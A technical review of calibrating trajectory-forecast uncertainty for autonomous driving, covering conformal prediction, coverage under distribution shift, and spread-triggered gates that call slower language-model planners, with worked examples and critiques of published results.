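| Leaving the road or the route | Yes or no; AlpaSim allows 4 m from the logged route | A safe detour can count as a failure |
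| Near miss | Shortest time to collision | Depends on how the simulated traffic reacts |
| Lack of progress | Distance covered along the route | A correct stop can count as a failure |

Testing these outcomes separately is better than using one combined score, because if spread predicts a low combined score, it may only be predicting that the car will wait. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) notes that when a gap is too narrow to pass, a metric based on reaching the goal scores a correct stop the same as a failure. In the comparison by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, the planner with the best collision score on NAVSIM ranked fifth of eight on Bench2Drive, which they attribute to penalties for slow driving. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners differed by only 0.02 in driving score, and route completion had to be separated from infractions to show how each planner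 traded progress against safety.

The same ranking measures apply to these outcomes. *GroundControl* (2026), a study of navigation agents, tests its uncertainty score against whether the agent succeeded and reports the excess area over a perfect ordering, where 0 is ideal. However, 70% of the weight in that score comes from the agent's past movements, such as going back and forth, whereas a driving gate needs a warning before the car makes a mistake.

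The test must run with the gate switched off. If a wide spread makes the car brake, the braking may prevent a collision, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

The test also needs many scenes. The planner DiffusionDrive had at-fault collisions in about 41 (9.3%) of AlpaSim's 441 scenes. With so few collisions, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.6 and 0.8. Running each scene several times, with random variation in how other road users behave, gives a failure rate for each scene instead of a single yes or no. This removes much of the randomness of testing on one recorded future, but only to the extent that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

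## Calibrating the spread

A signal can rank scenes well even if its values have no absolute meaning. Multiplying every spread by ten would not change the order of the scenes or any measure of ranking quality. A gate that sends the widest fifth of forecasts to a slower model needs only that order. A gate with a fixed threshold also needs a spread of, say, 8 m to indicate the same level of uncertainty in every city and after every retraining. A planner that avoids a region labelled 90%, or limits its probability of collision, needs predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies.

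According to *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), a plan that looks safe can end in a collision if the planner uses uncalibrated regions that are too small (overconfidence). If the regions are too large (underconfidence), the vehicle may fail to make progress.

### Mode probabilities and position regions

An engineer has to calibrate both the mode probabilities and the position regions, and either can be right while the other is wrong. If the mode probabilities are calibrated, drivers turn in a quarter of the cases where the model gives a turn a probability of 0.25. If the position regions are calibrated, the real position falls inside the 90% region in 90% of scenes. A model's turn probabilities might be exactly right while its predicted turning path is 3 m too wide. Marvi and colleagues reported a calibration error of 0.01 for their evidential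 model, but that figure covers only its mode probabilities.

The usual test for mode probabilities is a reliability diagram. The engineer records the probability of every mode in every held-out forecast and whether the driver followed it. The engineer then sorts the modes into bins by probability, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and plots the share the driver followed in each bin against the bin's average probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If 1,000 modes have an average probability of 0.75 but the driver followed only 600 of them, the point is at 0.60, below the diagonal, and the model is overconfident in that bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of modes in each bin.

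The ECE can hide the errors that matter most. If a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to turns that happen 6% of the time, the gap is only 0.04, but the model understates their probability by a factor of three. The diagram also needs a rule for deciding which mode happened, usually the candidate nearest the recorded path. Near-duplicate candidates make that choice arbitrary, so the engineer should merge them first.

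A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. If a fifth of all drivers turn at junctions, a model that gives turning a probability of 0.2 at every junction is perfectly calibrated, but its entropy never changes, so a gate could not use it to distinguish one junction from another.

Position regions need a quantile test. For a Gaussian forecast with centre μ and covariance Σ, the squared distance of the real position y from the centre, measured in standard deviations, is

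d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

If the forecast is calibrated, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the probability that d² is at most c is 1 − exp(−c/2). The ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations should therefore contain 39%, 86% and 99% of real positions. The familiar 68% for one standard deviation applies only in one dimension. The 90% ellipse extends to 2.15 standard deviations. The engineer plots the share of real positions inside each ellipse against the stated level.

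In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) ran this test on models that predict pedestrians' paths. They trained Social-LSTM, an established model, separately on several sets of recordings, using the same loss each time. The model was overconfident on one set, where its ellipse at two standard deviations contained 67% of real positions instead of the expected 86%. It was underconfident on another, where its ellipse at one standard deviation contained 67% instead of the expected 39%.

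When a forecast has several modes, its 90% region is not an ellipse, but the engineer can run an equivalent test by drawing samples from the forecast and finding the share with a higher predicted density than the real position. For a calibrated model, that share is at most 0.9 in 90% of scenes, at most 0.5 in 50% of scenes, and so on.

### The 2024 study of vehicle predictors

Cao, Chen and colleagues reported in *CCTR* (AAAI 2024) that four published vehicle predictors were overconfident. They trained the predictors on Argoverse and tested them on 10,000 scenes. For each level p, they measured how often the real position was at or below the predicted p-quantile. This fraction was less than p for all four predictors, although 14.37% of individual predictions were underconfident. Calibration error tended to rise with speed, acceleration and time horizon, and to fall as the number of nearby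 cars rose.

The evidence for overconfidence is weaker than it looks. The paper's definition counts a position only if both of its coordinates are below their p-quantiles. If the errors in the two directions are independent and each is perfectly calibrated, that happens with probability p², not p. The gap between p and p² averages 0.17 and reaches 0.25. In the paper's main comparison, which added a fifth predictor, the average calibration error was 0.15 to 0.16 and the largest was 0.22. If the curves were computed as defined, a perfectly calibrated predictor could have scored about the same. Testing each direction separately, or using d², avoids the problem.

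*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* describes its learned vehicle predictors as systematically underconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.13 to 0.20 at every prediction horizon. More recent results like this one do not point to general overconfidence.

### Rescaling a finished forecast

Temperature scaling corrects mode probabilities with one number. It uses the same formula as the temperature in decoding, but the engineer fits T to data:

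1. Run the trained predictor on held-out scenes and note which mode happened in each.
2. For a range of values of T, compute the average of −ln p, where p is the rescaled probability of the mode that happened.
3. Keep the T with the lowest average and apply it to every later forecast.

If the best T were 1.5, the oncoming car's probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.05 would become 0.42, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.09. The candidates do not move and the most probable one remains the same, so the prediction errors do not change. However, a single T cannot correct a model that is overconfident at junctions and underconfident on open roads.

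Variance scaling calibrates position regions by multiplying every predicted covariance by the same factor, s². For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the s² that makes the held-out positions most likely is half the average of d², the squared Mahalanobis distance between the predicted mean and the actual position. If d² averages 4.5 on held-out scenes instead of the ideal 2, s² is 2.25 and every ellipse becomes 1.5 times as wide. A few very large errors can dominate that average and make all the ellipses too wide. In a forecast with several modes, variance scaling also leaves the distance between modes unchanged.

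Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a curve that maps stated coverage levels to observed ones. If the 90% region contains 80% of real positions, the curve maps 90% to 80%, and an engineer who wants 80% coverage uses the region labelled 90%.

Cao and colleagues compared methods like these with a scale factor chosen separately for each prediction. A small network computes the factor from the vehicle's speed and acceleration, its distance to other cars, the number of cars nearby, and an overhead view of the scene. They also added a training penalty on the difference between the predicted variance and the squared error. About 13% of the factors reduced the variance, which a single factor above 1 cannot do. For HiVT, the expected calibration error was 0.149 originally, 0.143 with one factor for all predictions, and 0.130 with their method. However, a lower value under their definition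 does not necessarily mean better calibration.

Their other test, which avoids that definition, sorted one predictor's forecasts by variance into ten groups and correlated each group's variance with its average error. The correlation was −0.01 for the original forecasts, 0.79 for the strongest of the older methods and 0.95 for theirs. Averaging within groups removes most of the randomness, so 0.95 is not comparable with correlations over single scenes. But the result shows that scaling each prediction separately can improve the ranking, which multiplying every variance by the same number cannot change.

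### Training the model to be calibrated

Predictors that output Gaussians usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded positions. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that a network can lower this loss by improving its predicted centres without learning a meaningful covariance. Their alternative loss compares the distribution of the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², over all pedestrians at a given moment with the chi-squared distribution and penalises the difference. A separate term penalises errors in the predicted centre.

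They tested the loss on DSTIGCN, the newest of their predictors. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated and observed coverage over 100 levels.

| Test recordings | Loss | Calibration error | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same places as in training | Standard | 0.109 | 0.56 m |
| Same places as in training | Calibration-aware | 0.056 | 1.11 m |
| Places left out of training | Standard | 0.196 | 0.62 m |
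| Places left out of training | Calibration-aware | 0.152 | 0.66 m |

In familiar places, the new loss halved the calibration error but doubled the average displacement error (ADE). Most of that increase came from one small dataset, where the suggested cause is overfitting. In unfamiliar places, the new loss reduced accuracy only slightly but also improved calibration less, and at one of the four locations it made calibration worse.

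Penalising large values of d² does not work, because a network can reduce d² by widening its ellipses. A version of Social-LSTM trained that way had about twice the calibration error of the original (0.248 against 0.120). The chi-squared loss avoids this fault, but it depends only on the distribution of d² over everyone in the scene, so the loss could be low even if the ellipses were too small for half the pedestrians and too large for the rest.

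### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the predictor's errors on held-out scenes to set the size of the regions, without changing the predictor. It needs a score that measures how wrong each forecast was, and a natural choice for calibrating spread is the distance from the real endpoint to the nearest candidate, divided by the spread. With 500 held-out scenes and a target coverage of 90%, the procedure takes the 451st smallest score and multiplies it by the spread in a new scene to get the radius of the region around each candidate.

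1. Compute the score for each of the 500 scenes and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
2. Find the rank ⌈(500 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = ⌈450.9⌉ = 451.
3. Take the 451st smallest score. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. In a new scene, multiply that score by the scene's spread and draw a circle of this radius around every candidate's endpoint.

The oncoming car's spread is 11.3 m, so its four circles have a radius of 6.8 m. On the open road, where the spread is 0.8 m, the radius is 0.5 m.

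The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new scene is drawn in the same way as the 500 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 501 possible ranks. The chance that it ranks 451st or lower is 451/501, or 90.02%. This holds regardless of the shape of the errors or the quality of the predictor.

The procedure also assumes nothing about the spread. If random numbers replaced the spread, the regions would still reach 90% coverage but would be larger than necessary, so coverage doesn't show that the spread is informative. A better test is to repeat the procedure with the plain distance in metres as the score. If dividing by the spread doesn't make the average region smaller at the same coverage, the spread adds nothing. The spread also needs a minimum value, such as 0.5 m, because a forecast whose candidates coincide would otherwise get a region of zero size.

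### What nearest-candidate coverage promises

On average, in nine out of ten new scenes, at least one candidate will end within the radius of the real endpoint. That could be any of the candidates, so a planner has no guarantee if it avoids only the circle around the most probable one. It has to avoid every circle, and at the junction four circles with a radius of 6.8 m would leave little room to drive.

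The guarantee also covers only the endpoint of one vehicle. If twenty vehicles were independent and each was inside its circles 90% of the time, all twenty would be inside only 12% of the time. Scoring each scene by the largest score over all its vehicles and time steps gives joint coverage, but makes the regions larger.

The shape of the region affects how useful the result is. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compares a single box around all possible futures with a union of smaller regions, one per mode. Both covered about 90% of real paths. On Argoverse 2, the union's volume was smaller by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, equivalent to about a fivefold reduction in each of the 24 dimensions.

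However, designing a better shape uses up held-out data. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares several shapes for vehicle forecasts over 500 calibration runs with a 95% coverage target. All met the target in every run, with a lowest coverage of 95.4%. But one method kept only a quarter of its calibration data for setting the final threshold. Its coverage varied much more between runs, so it needed a much higher average coverage to give the same confidence.

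The true coverage also depends on which 500 scenes the engineer happened to collect. The 90% is an average over all the sets that could have been collected. Coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so a particular set could easily give 88%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on image classification with 1,000 calibration images. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave at least 90%.

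One remedy is to use a higher rank. To be 90% confident of at least 90% coverage with K scenes, one of their methods raises the quantile level from 0.9 to

0.9 + √(ln(10)/(2K))

For 500 scenes, this level is 0.948, so the engineer takes the 475th score instead of the 451st. An exact version of the correction produced smaller regions in testing and still gave at least 90% coverage for 90.4% of the calibration sets.

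### Conformal prediction on the motorway

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* combines conformal prediction with a physical model of the car, using drone recordings of German motorways. A network takes three seconds of past motion and predicts distributions of acceleration and turning rate for the next five seconds. The method draws samples from these distributions and uses equations for how a car moves to convert each sample into a path. It does this for five separately trained networks, or for 20 runs of one network with dropout. The spread of the resulting positions gives a covariance at each time step.

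The conformal score is d, the distance between the real position and the average forecast, measured in standard deviations. With 685 calibration scenes and a coverage target of 95%, the method takes the 652nd smallest score at each time step and scales the ellipse by it. On the test scenes, coverage was 95.4% for the ensemble and 95.7% for dropout.

The paper reports coverage of 62.0% and 67.5% before this step. These figures probably describe ellipses at one standard deviation, not 95% ellipses, for which they would indicate severe overconfidence. The paper's plot also shows observed coverage above stated coverage at most levels. For another variant of the model, the paper reports 42.4% coverage at the 95% level and an ECE of 0.08. These two figures are inconsistent, because if the 95% ellipse contained only 42.4% of positions, the smaller ellipses could contain no more, and the ECE would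 be at least 0.16.

A calibrated ellipse at one standard deviation contains 39% of positions, so on this reading the original models were underconfident. The conformal ellipses were about 1.2 to 1.3 times as wide as the original ones, while a Gaussian's 95% ellipse is 2.4 times as wide as its one-standard-deviation ellipse. Conformal prediction therefore seems to have roughly halved the width of the models' 95% regions, which also suggests underconfidence.

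Scaling the variance before the conformal step made almost no difference. Doubling every standard deviation halves every score and therefore the chosen quantile, so the final region stays the same size. The conformal step calibrated only one coverage level, not the whole distribution, and the ECE over all levels was still 0.11 afterwards.

The 95% target applies to each time step separately, so a car can leave its ellipse at some point in far more than 5% of scenes. For ten time steps, an engineer could guarantee 95% coverage of the whole path by setting each step's target to 99.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration scenes.

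### Average coverage and group coverage

A test of average coverage can miss poor coverage at junctions, where the regions matter most. Suppose 10% of scenes are junctions, with 60% coverage, and coverage elsewhere is 93.3%. The average is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% ≈ 90%, which meets the target, but the real endpoint is outside the region in four out of ten junction scenes.

Group-wise conformal prediction computes a separate quantile for each type of scene. The threshold for junctions would be the 46th smallest score among the 50 junctions in the 500 calibration scenes. Coverage would be less precise with only 50 scenes, since the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, three times that of the full set.

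Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this on nuPlan with forecasts from GameFormer. They measured errors along and across the road, took the smallest error among the candidates, and modelled how errors at different times depend on one another. A path counts as covered only if a single candidate's regions contain it at every time step. The table shows their results for a 90% target, with the radius of a circle of the same area added for scale.

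| Scene type | Coverage | Average region | Equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 8.6 m |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 14.8 m |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 92.8% | 118 m² | 6.1 m |
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 5.5 m |

Coverage was close to or above the target in every group, but the region at intersections was seven times as large as in normal driving. Its size reflects the predictor's errors there, which calibration made measurable but did not correct. With an equivalent radius of 15 m, the region is too large for most planners to drive around.

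Several of the groups depend on what a vehicle is doing, such as changing lane to the left or starting a right turn. A car can use the threshold for lane changes only if it recognises the lane change before it happens. Groups based on the map, the speed or the number of distinct candidates avoid this problem.

For a gate, the most useful way to group scenes is by the spread itself. Suppose coverage is 99% in the half of scenes with the widest spreads and 81% in the other half. The average is again 90%, but the narrow forecasts, which do not trigger the gate, are overconfident. Separate thresholds for narrow, medium and wide forecasts would correct this. No method can guarantee exact coverage for every scene without further assumptions, so the engineer has to choose which groups to calibrate for.

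Adaptive conformal prediction changes the threshold while the car drives. If αₜ is the miss rate that the method currently aims for, the usual update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − mₜ)

where mₜ is 1 if the last region missed and 0 if it did not. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Over a long drive, the miss rate approaches 10% even if the traffic changes. The method reacts only after misses, though, and a five-second forecast takes five seconds to check. A car that drives for an hour on a motorway and then enters a town will begin there with regions suited to the motorway. Shu and colleagues propose updating the calibration with observations from roadside sensors, but they did not test the idea.

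### New places and unfamiliar driving

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the new scene could have appeared anywhere among the calibration scenes without changing the odds. A new city or a different mix of manoeuvres can break that assumption. On nuScenes, Long and colleagues calibrated regions on straight driving with a 90% coverage target, but the regions covered only 66.9% of turns. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the errors. An engineer who checks calibration only by city could therefore miss the poor coverage on turns.

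Wang and colleagues judge in their survey that current predictors often overstate uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new, complex or interactive ones, but they give no measurements. If they are right, spread is least reliable as a warning where a warning matters most. The pedestrian results of Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues partly fit this view. The standard model's calibration error rose from 0.109 to 0.196 in unfamiliar places, but this error is an average of absolute gaps, so it does not show whether the model overstated or understated uncertainty. By contrast, *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* reports regions that were too large in unfamiliar driving. In a test that split nuScenes by speed, the regions covered 89.7% of paths at familiar speeds and 99.8% at unfamiliar ones, against a 90% target.

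If the engineer can bound the change, conformal prediction can allow for it. Long and colleagues assume that a fraction ρ of scenes may change arbitrarily, while the scores of the others may rise by up to η. To correct the threshold, they raise the quantile level by ρ and add η to the resulting score. With 500 scenes and ρ = 0.03, the threshold is the 490th score plus η. The method works only if ρ is smaller than the allowed miss rate, because if more than 10% of scenes can change arbitrarily, nobody can guarantee 90% coverage. The engineer also has to choose ρ and η before seeing the new place.

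*When Environments Shift* (2026) instead uses a generative model to produce synthetic data for the new environment, then enlarges the regions to allow for the remaining mismatch. In one of its driving simulations, the ego vehicle collided with the other vehicles when ordinary regions failed to cover them, but stayed safe with the enlarged regions.

### Video frames and the car's own influence

Consecutive video frames also break the assumption, because two frames a tenth of a second apart have almost the same score. At ten frames per second, 500 frames cover less than a minute of driving. Taking frames from several drives may not fix this. If an engineer takes 50 frames from each of ten drives, and scores within a drive have a correlation of 0.8, the standard formula for clustered samples shows that the 500 frames estimate an average only about as precisely as 12 independent scenes would.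 The calculation still gives rank 451, but the regions could be far too small or too large.

The engineer should keep all data from a drive in the same split and take one score from each separate encounter. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) takes one score per interaction by using the largest error over the entire interaction.

The car's own behavior influences other road users. Engineers usually collect calibration data while the car ignores uncertainty. Once the car starts using the prediction regions, it leaves more room or waits longer, and other drivers respond. The prediction errors then come from a kind of traffic that the calibration data did not contain.

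Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles crossing paths and measured how often a vehicle's actual position was outside its region. Only the ego vehicle used conformal regions in the two-vehicle simulations, but all the vehicles used them in the three-vehicle simulations.

| Vehicles | Target miss rate | Calibrated once | Recalibrated repeatedly | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
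| Three | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

Calibrating once made the regions far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three, so a fixed safety factor would not have corrected both. The remedy is to drive with the current regions, collect new interactions, recompute the quantile and adjust the regions part of the way towards it, repeating until they stop changing. The last column shows the results when the predictor is also retrained in each round.

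The process settles if each change in the regions leads to a smaller change in the next round. Binny and Dixit prove this under assumptions about how smoothly the vehicles' behaviour responds to the size of the regions. In the test with three vehicles, the regions began to change again in further rounds without retraining, so the balance was unstable. The same feedback affects any car that brakes or calls a slower model when the spread is wide. Changing the gate's threshold changes how the car drives, so the engineer then needs calibration data from driving with the new threshold.

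## Triggering extra computation when the spread is large

A fast planner produces a new plan on every cycle, often ten times a second. A slow system is a larger reasoning model, usually a language model or a vision-language model (which processes images as well as text), that takes too long to run on every cycle. In the usual arrangement, the fast planner always steers the car and the slow system occasionally supplies guidance.

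This guidance is often an extra input to the fast planner rather than a trajectory. In *ASSCG*, a language model with 13 billion parameters outputs a list of numbers that the fast planner combines with its own encoding of the scene. In *FASIONAD++* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about the scene and names a high-level action, and the fast planner then plans again with these answers as extra input. If the guidance arrives late, the car still has a plan, though a less well-informed one.

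Besides the signal, the designer of a gate has to choose a threshold, a limit on the number of calls, a deadline for the answer, and what the car does until the answer arrives.

### Setting the threshold from a budget

If the slow system may run in 10% of frames, the engineer runs the fast planner over representative drives with the gate switched off and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the resulting spreads. This works even if the spreads are uncalibrated.

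The computer may not be able to run that many calls. Ten percent of frames means one call per second on average. If each call takes 2 s and the computer handles one at a time, it can finish only half of them. The budget then has to stay below 5% of frames, and well below it in practice, because wide forecasts come in clusters.

Frames with a high spread come in clusters, so there may be fewer calls than frames above the threshold. If the spread stays high for 3 s as the car approaches a junction, 30 frames exceed the threshold, but one call may serve them all. The engineer should therefore replay the complete gate over the recorded drives, including the length of each call and any reuse of old answers, and adjust the threshold until the number of calls is acceptable.

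A gate that meets its compute budget on average can still call the slow system very often in town. Suppose 80% of frames come from motorways, where 2% exceed the threshold, and 20% come from town, where 42% do. The average is 10%, but the rate in town is more than four times that. A cap on calls per minute would limit the load, but the slow system would then process the first frames to exceed the threshold rather than those with the widest spread.

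The gate takes time too. If a share r of scenes goes to the slow system, the average time per scene is

t = t_fast + t_gate + r × t_slow

*ASSCG* gives all of these values for a test on NAVSIM: 97 ms for the fast planner, 19 ms for the gate, 355 ms for the slow planner, and a call rate of about 40%. The formula gives 258 ms, close to the measured average of about 270 ms, which includes some shared processing. Running the slow planner alone took about 350 ms. This gate takes the fast planner's trajectory as input, so the fast planner has to run first in every scene. The gate would save no time at call rates above about 67%.

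### The deadline and the wait

A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 30 m during a 2 s call. If the answer might be to stop, the car also needs room to brake. With speed v, call time t and deceleration a, the gate has to open at least this far from the point of conflict:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With comfortable braking at 3 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 67.5 m to stop, including 30 m travelled while the extra computation runs and 37.5 m of braking. If the gate triggers that computation when the vehicle is 45 m from the path of the turning car, only 15 m remain when the result is ready. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

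Many language models miss such a deadline by a wide margin. *LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists decision times of 3.0 to 5.6 s for earlier planners based on language models, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 45 to 84 m. Some of those times include sending data over a network. The paper's own model has 1.7 billion parameters and takes 0.19 s, during which the car travels 2.9 m.

While the slow system runs, the fast planner keeps planning from new sensor data, using the slow system's previous guidance or none. The car can also slow down to gain time. When the slow system's answer arrives, the car's software should check how old it is and whether the scene still resembles the one the slow system analyzed. For example, advice to let an oncoming car turn first is useless if that car has already turned.

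*ASSCG* delayed all guidance from the slow system by three frames in nuPlan, and the driving score fell only from 67.28 to 66.76. The simulation runs at ten frames a second, so the delay was 0.3 s. The planner took 0.80 s per frame when it called the slow system on every frame and 0.32 s when it called it on every fifth frame, which implies about 0.6 s for the slow system and 0.2 s for the rest. On a car that replanned ten times a second, the guidance would be about six frames late, twice the delay tested.

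### What existing triggers measure

Published triggers often go by the name of uncertainty, but few of them measure the distance between candidate trajectories.

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FASIONAD*, built an early example. Their fast planner proposes several trajectories for each navigation command, and a reward model scores each one for safety, comfort, efficiency and energy use. They model the reward r with a Laplace distribution around the predicted reward r̂:

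p(r) = (1/2b) exp(−|r − r̂|/b)

The scale b is the expected absolute difference between the reward and its prediction, so a large b means the predicted score is unreliable. The fast planner works alone only if the reward is above a threshold and the uncertainty is low. Otherwise the vision-language model runs.

Both FASIONAD papers describe this measure as uncertainty in the predicted waypoints, but its formula contains only rewards. When a parked van blocks the lane and the car can pass it on either side, the two candidate trajectories are several metres apart, but the gate does not trigger extra computation if both score well and reliably. It does trigger extra computation when all the candidates coincide but score badly, even though the geometric spread is zero.

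In the later version, Qian and colleagues compared this trigger with an asynchronous arrangement that ignores uncertainty, using recorded nuScenes drives.

| Rule for calling the slow system | Calls | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, no uncertainty estimate | 23.08% | 0.66 m | 0.18% |
| Reward uncertainty | 8.74% | 0.69 m | 0.18% |

The trigger removed 62% of the calls and reduced accuracy by 3 cm. That is a good tradeoff, but it doesn't show that the trigger picked the right scenes, because the comparison didn't include a gate that called the slow system at random in 8.74% of frames. Such a gate might have done as well. The test was also only open-loop.

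The combined system's reported speed is 7.0 frames per second, compared with 6.7 for its fast planner, GenAD, on its own. Adding a vision-language model should not make the planner faster, so the 7.0 figure probably excludes the time spent running that model.

Yao and colleagues' planner optimises more trajectories when the probability is split among several actions. Their language model runs at regular intervals and assigns a probability to each of 12 actions, which combine four choices of speed (accelerate, decelerate, cruise or stop) with three of lane (left, right or keep). The planner then optimises a separate trajectory for every action with a probability of at least 0.1, and selects one by weighing the action's probability against the trajectory's quality. It therefore prepares one trajectory if a single action has a probability of 0.95, but four if four actions have probabilities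 of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

So this trigger counts plausible actions before any trajectories exist. To produce the training data, Yao and colleagues had a large language model choose an action ten times for each scene, with some randomness, and weighted each vote by a confidence score. If all the votes have equal confidence, a single vote gives a probability of 0.1, so with this threshold the planner considers roughly every action that won at least one vote.

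In a component test relevant to the signal, they trained a version of the planner on only the most probable action in each scene, so the training targets no longer divided probability among several actions. Restoring the divided targets raised the success rate in three of four test settings and lowered it in the fourth, each time by three scenarios or fewer out of more than 250. The targets also affect which trajectory the planner selects, so even a clear gain would not have shown whether the rule for adding candidates helped.

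The system's second trigger fires only after a collision or an unexplained standstill. It makes the language model write an explanation of its last decision, which takes about 16.5 s. A car at 15 m/s would travel almost 250 m in that time, so the explanation can only improve later drives.

The title of *ThinkDrive* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as "uncertainty-triggered causal deliberation". Other systems learn when to use extra computation instead of following a hand-written rule. *AdaDrive* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) learns when to activate a language model, and *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reserve reasoning for challenging scenes. *An adaptive multimodal end to end autonomous driving framework* (2026) learns from the disagreement between a light controller and a reasoning model.

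### When waiting beats computing

In *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, Manas and Paschke (2026) use less computation rather than more when the forecast is ambiguous. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules that must hold over time, such as keeping a minimum distance. Their planner normally solves an optimisation problem every 0.1 s to find one ego trajectory that keeps this distance from every predicted path of every other road user. It uses the mode probabilities only to decide whether to skip this optimisation.

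The planner considers skipping the full planning problem at a given step if another road user is within 9 m and the two most likely modes differ in probability by less than 0.25. It also does so if at least three road users are within 9 m, or if one is within 3 m and closing in across the car's path. It then runs a safety check, simulating each of a fixed set of acceleration and steering commands for up to 1.5 s against all the predicted paths and picking the one with the largest worst-case clearance. If that command keeps the minimum distance throughout, the car applies it for 0.1 s and reassesses. Otherwise, the planner solves the full problem.

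The oncoming car at the junction has a gap of exactly 0.25, so it narrowly fails the first condition. The three near-identical paths on the open road would satisfy that condition at close range, but this false alarm does little harm here because the safety check has to pass anyway.

In simulation, the planner skipped 10.5% of all steps and 16.5% to 22.0% of steps at intersections. It succeeded in 298 of 300 episodes without a collision, and Manas and Paschke recorded no failure to yield in the 1,031 skipped steps at intersections. Skipping did no visible harm, but nobody knows whether it helped, because none of the six planners they compared with this one differs from it only in whether it skips steps. The constraints that the optimisation enforces don't formally apply to skipped steps.

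In their timings, the planner took 110.8 ms on average, but 5% of its calls took more than 360.5 ms, over three times the length of a control step, so an engineer should not set a deadline from the average.

The case for waiting depends on the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the oncoming driver is equally likely to turn or go straight, and that within half a second, 80% of drivers who will turn begin to slow or steer, as do 10% of those who won't. If the ego vehicle detects this movement, the probability of a turn rises from 0.50 to 0.89. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.18. On average, the entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.42 nats. A 2 s call made at the start would take four of these half-second intervals, and its answer would still be based on images from before the driver moved.

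Waiting for the next image doesn't help if it will be just as hard to interpret. A construction site with an unfamiliar layout is still unfamiliar half a second later, so the slow system is more likely to help there. A gate with access to an ensemble could therefore call the slow system when the models disagree, and wait when each model predicts the same split between turning and going straight.

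The car can also wait only as long as a safe option remains. At 15 m/s, it travels 7.5 m in half a second and needs another 37.5 m to brake comfortably. If it is less than 45 m from the conflict, it can't wait half a second and still stop comfortably in time.

### Rapid on-off switching

When a gate has only one threshold and the spread is close to it, small fluctuations can switch the gate on and off repeatedly, even though little changes on the road. This behavior, called chattering, causes unnecessary calls. If the plan changes each time the guidance comes or goes, the car may also alternate between braking and accelerating.

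In an invented sequence of ten frames, a single spread threshold of 8 m starts the extra computation three times. The usual way to reduce this switching is to use two thresholds, a higher one that starts the computation and a lower one that stops it.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (m) | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
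| Threshold of 8 m | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| Open at 8 m, close at 7 m | off | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |
| Open at 9 m, close at 7 m | off | off | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |

The gate opens once with either pair of thresholds. Opening at 9 m shortens the time the gate is open but delays the call by half a second, or another 7.5 m of travel at 15 m/s. Opening at 8 m avoids the delay and, with one call per opening, requires no extra computation.

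A minimum hold time instead keeps the gate in its new state for a fixed period after each switch, such as one second, regardless of the spread. This limits the number of switches even if the spread swings widely, but the designer needs an exception for sudden events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. The system can also keep using the last guidance after the gate closes, as long as it still fits the scene, so that the plan doesn't change abruptly.

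### A gate that can query, reuse or ignore

*ASSCG* trains a gate to manage this reuse by selecting one of three actions in every frame. "Query" calls the slow system and stores its guidance, "cache" reuses the stored guidance, and "drop" makes the fast planner ignore that guidance for the frame.

Drop exists because the slow system's guidance can do harm. In one straight-driving example of 150 frames, a planner that called the slow system in every frame had a collision. The gated version called it only in frames 0, 22 and 89 and avoided the collision. In the first 25 frames, which the paper calls an equivalent interval, new queries would have changed almost nothing. Between frames 25 and 40, which it calls a failure interval, the guidance made the plan worse.

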